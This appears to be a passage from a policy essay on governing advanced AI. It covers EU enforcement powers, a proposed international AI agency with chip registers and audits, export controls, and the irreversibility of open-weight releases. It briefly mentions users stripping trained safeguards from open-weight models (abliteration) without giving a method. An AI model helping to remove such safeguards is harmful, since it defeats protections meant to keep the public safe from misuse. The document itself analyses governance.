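The EU can force companies to act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to the makers of models that could cause widespread harm, who must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could cause such harm.

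European governments consented to these rules in a full sense. France, Germany and Italy worried that regulating the most general models would stifle innovation, as Klein and Patrick note, and they negotiated over the text before all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. The governments can also propose and vote on amendments. OpenAI and Alibaba could lobby but had no vote. They can challenge the Commission in court, but they must ultimately obey the rules or stop offering their models in Europe.

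By the definitions used here, this is closer to a condition on access than to coercion. Companies know that governments regulate their own markets, and they had two years' notice of the Commission's powers. The EU is also using the leverage that a follower has as a large customer. Macron has suggested extending this approach by requiring companies to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they can access markets.

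The approach works best on companies that earn a lot in Europe. A foreign developer that gives away its weights and has no European office has little to lose, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it. The law also exempts military uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. These exemptions may put some dangerous work outside the Commission's authority, because a model can break into other companies' computers while its developer is still testing it.

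### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Besides an allied partnership to build advanced models, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency to spread strict rules to countries outside the EU. It would set safety standards, check that developers follow them and help poorer members benefit from AI. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects it for signs of weapons work.

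The agency would grow out of cooperation among national safety institutes. The institutes would first test new models and share their methods, and governments would then turn the best methods into common standards. Checks could begin with simple matters, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later, the agency might use cryptographic methods to monitor large training runs without seeing their contents. Physical inspections would come last and cover only the biggest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen racks for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

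A second agreement would give governments a reason to let the inspectors in. Belfield calls it the Secure Chips Agreement and bases it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that broke the agency's rules. A state that later complied could buy the chips again.

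Only a few countries would have to agree for the restriction to work, because the essential suppliers are in the United States and four of its partners. Many steps of the chip supply chain have between one and three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has at least six manufacturers. Belfield also argues that a country could not escape the agreement for long by stockpiling chips, because they soon become outdated.

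Members would keep a register of who owned each chip and audit it at random. Suppose a country has secretly diverted 10,000 of its million registered chips. If auditors ask to see 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Auditors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question from their own computer and timing the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of that computer.

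Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. Restrictions encourage smuggling and attempts to build rival chips, though he thinks existing export controls already do this. States outside the privileged group may resent the arrangement, as many resent the nuclear treaty. The arrangement may worsen relations with China. He replies that China is already cut off from the best chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

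That offer would be an inducement for China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already buy advanced chips from American companies, so a new demand that they accept inspections or lose their supply would be closer to coercion. An exporter could reduce this problem by writing the inspection requirement into contracts before the buyer builds its data centres.

Belfield nevertheless expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China's absence would be the plan's greatest weakness, since Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading American ones despite four years of chip controls. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals work only if leading models continue to need enormous computing power. If a state outside the agreement can train a dangerous model with fewer or older chips, the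 agency's inspections will not cover it.

### Agreed enforcement or unilateral denial

A government that doubts such an agreement will work can try on its own to keep dangerous technology from others. The United States did this with chips, and in June 2026 its order to Anthropic led to a worldwide suspension of two models.

Unilateral denial is much faster than negotiating rules. Washington's order took effect at once, while Baruch's commission negotiated for six months and achieved nothing. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not settle the terms of its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s. If open-weight models keep matching the leading closed ones within months, a committee that starts discussing a dangerous ability only once it appears will probably finish too late. Governments can shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand on which test results require a pause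 and who may order one.

Agreements allow better verification than coercion does. A satellite can spot a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but it cannot show what the computers inside are training, and neither can refusing to sell the owner more chips. Inspectors with a right of entry can learn much more. If each of 20 states has a 5 per cent chance of causing a breach that matters, the chance of avoiding one altogether is 36 per cent. Inspectors who detect and stop four out of five violations in time would cut each state's chance to 1 per cent and raise the chance of avoiding a breach to 82 per cent. But inspectors need the state's continuing consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

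Legitimacy also affects enforcement. Export controls depend on customs officers, banks and companies in many countries, who are more likely to look for smuggled chips if their own government helped to write the rules. CoCom's members could block changes to its lists, which gave them a reason to enforce the controls they had accepted. But a body that needs everyone's agreement may settle for a very short list. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment and got no agreement. CoCom gave every member a veto and lasted 44 years, but its rules were weaker than those he had proposed.

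CoCom also shows that consent and denial can go together, since its members agreed on what to deny the Soviet Union. Belfield's chip agreement would work the same way at first. Such an agreement may be enough to slow a rival, but a rule meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model needs the rival's agreement too. Washington and Beijing would both have to accept limits on their own developers, and neither has signed even the Paris Call.

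### Weights that nobody can recall

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Four of the nine, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty survived these failures because one country getting the bomb did not give it to every other country. Each new nuclear power still had to make its own uranium or plutonium, which takes years and large factories.

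By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model released in one state. If a company in a single country publishes weights that help people make biological weapons, other governments can punish the company, and the EU can order it to stop distributing the model, but they cannot find and delete every copy. Users can also strip out the safeguards the developer trained into a model, a practice known as abliteration. The Paris Call acknowledges this danger, but it commits developers only to recognising the importance of dealing with it.

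Because a release is permanent, the risk also builds up over time. If the chance of getting through one year without a breach is 36 per cent, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through two is about 13 per cent. Rules therefore have to take effect before release, while the developer has the only copy of the model and can test it, hold it back or offer it as a service that can be monitored and shut down. Theft can defeat these controls, so Belfield wants better security as well as better tests.

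Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is useful even if containment eventually fails. When a closed model is good at finding software flaws, its maker can give defenders access first, so that hospitals and banks can repair their systems before attackers can download a comparable model. A few extra months may prevent many attacks. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine takes longer than installing a software update.

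Strict limits on open weights would also remove one of the few protections that countries with little bargaining power have against being cut off from AI. Governments in countries like Kenya or Kazakhstan have good reason to reject a rule that leaves all the best models on computers in two countries. They might accept a rule limited to models that failed specific danger tests, if they had a say in the tests and a firm promise of access to the models that stayed closed.
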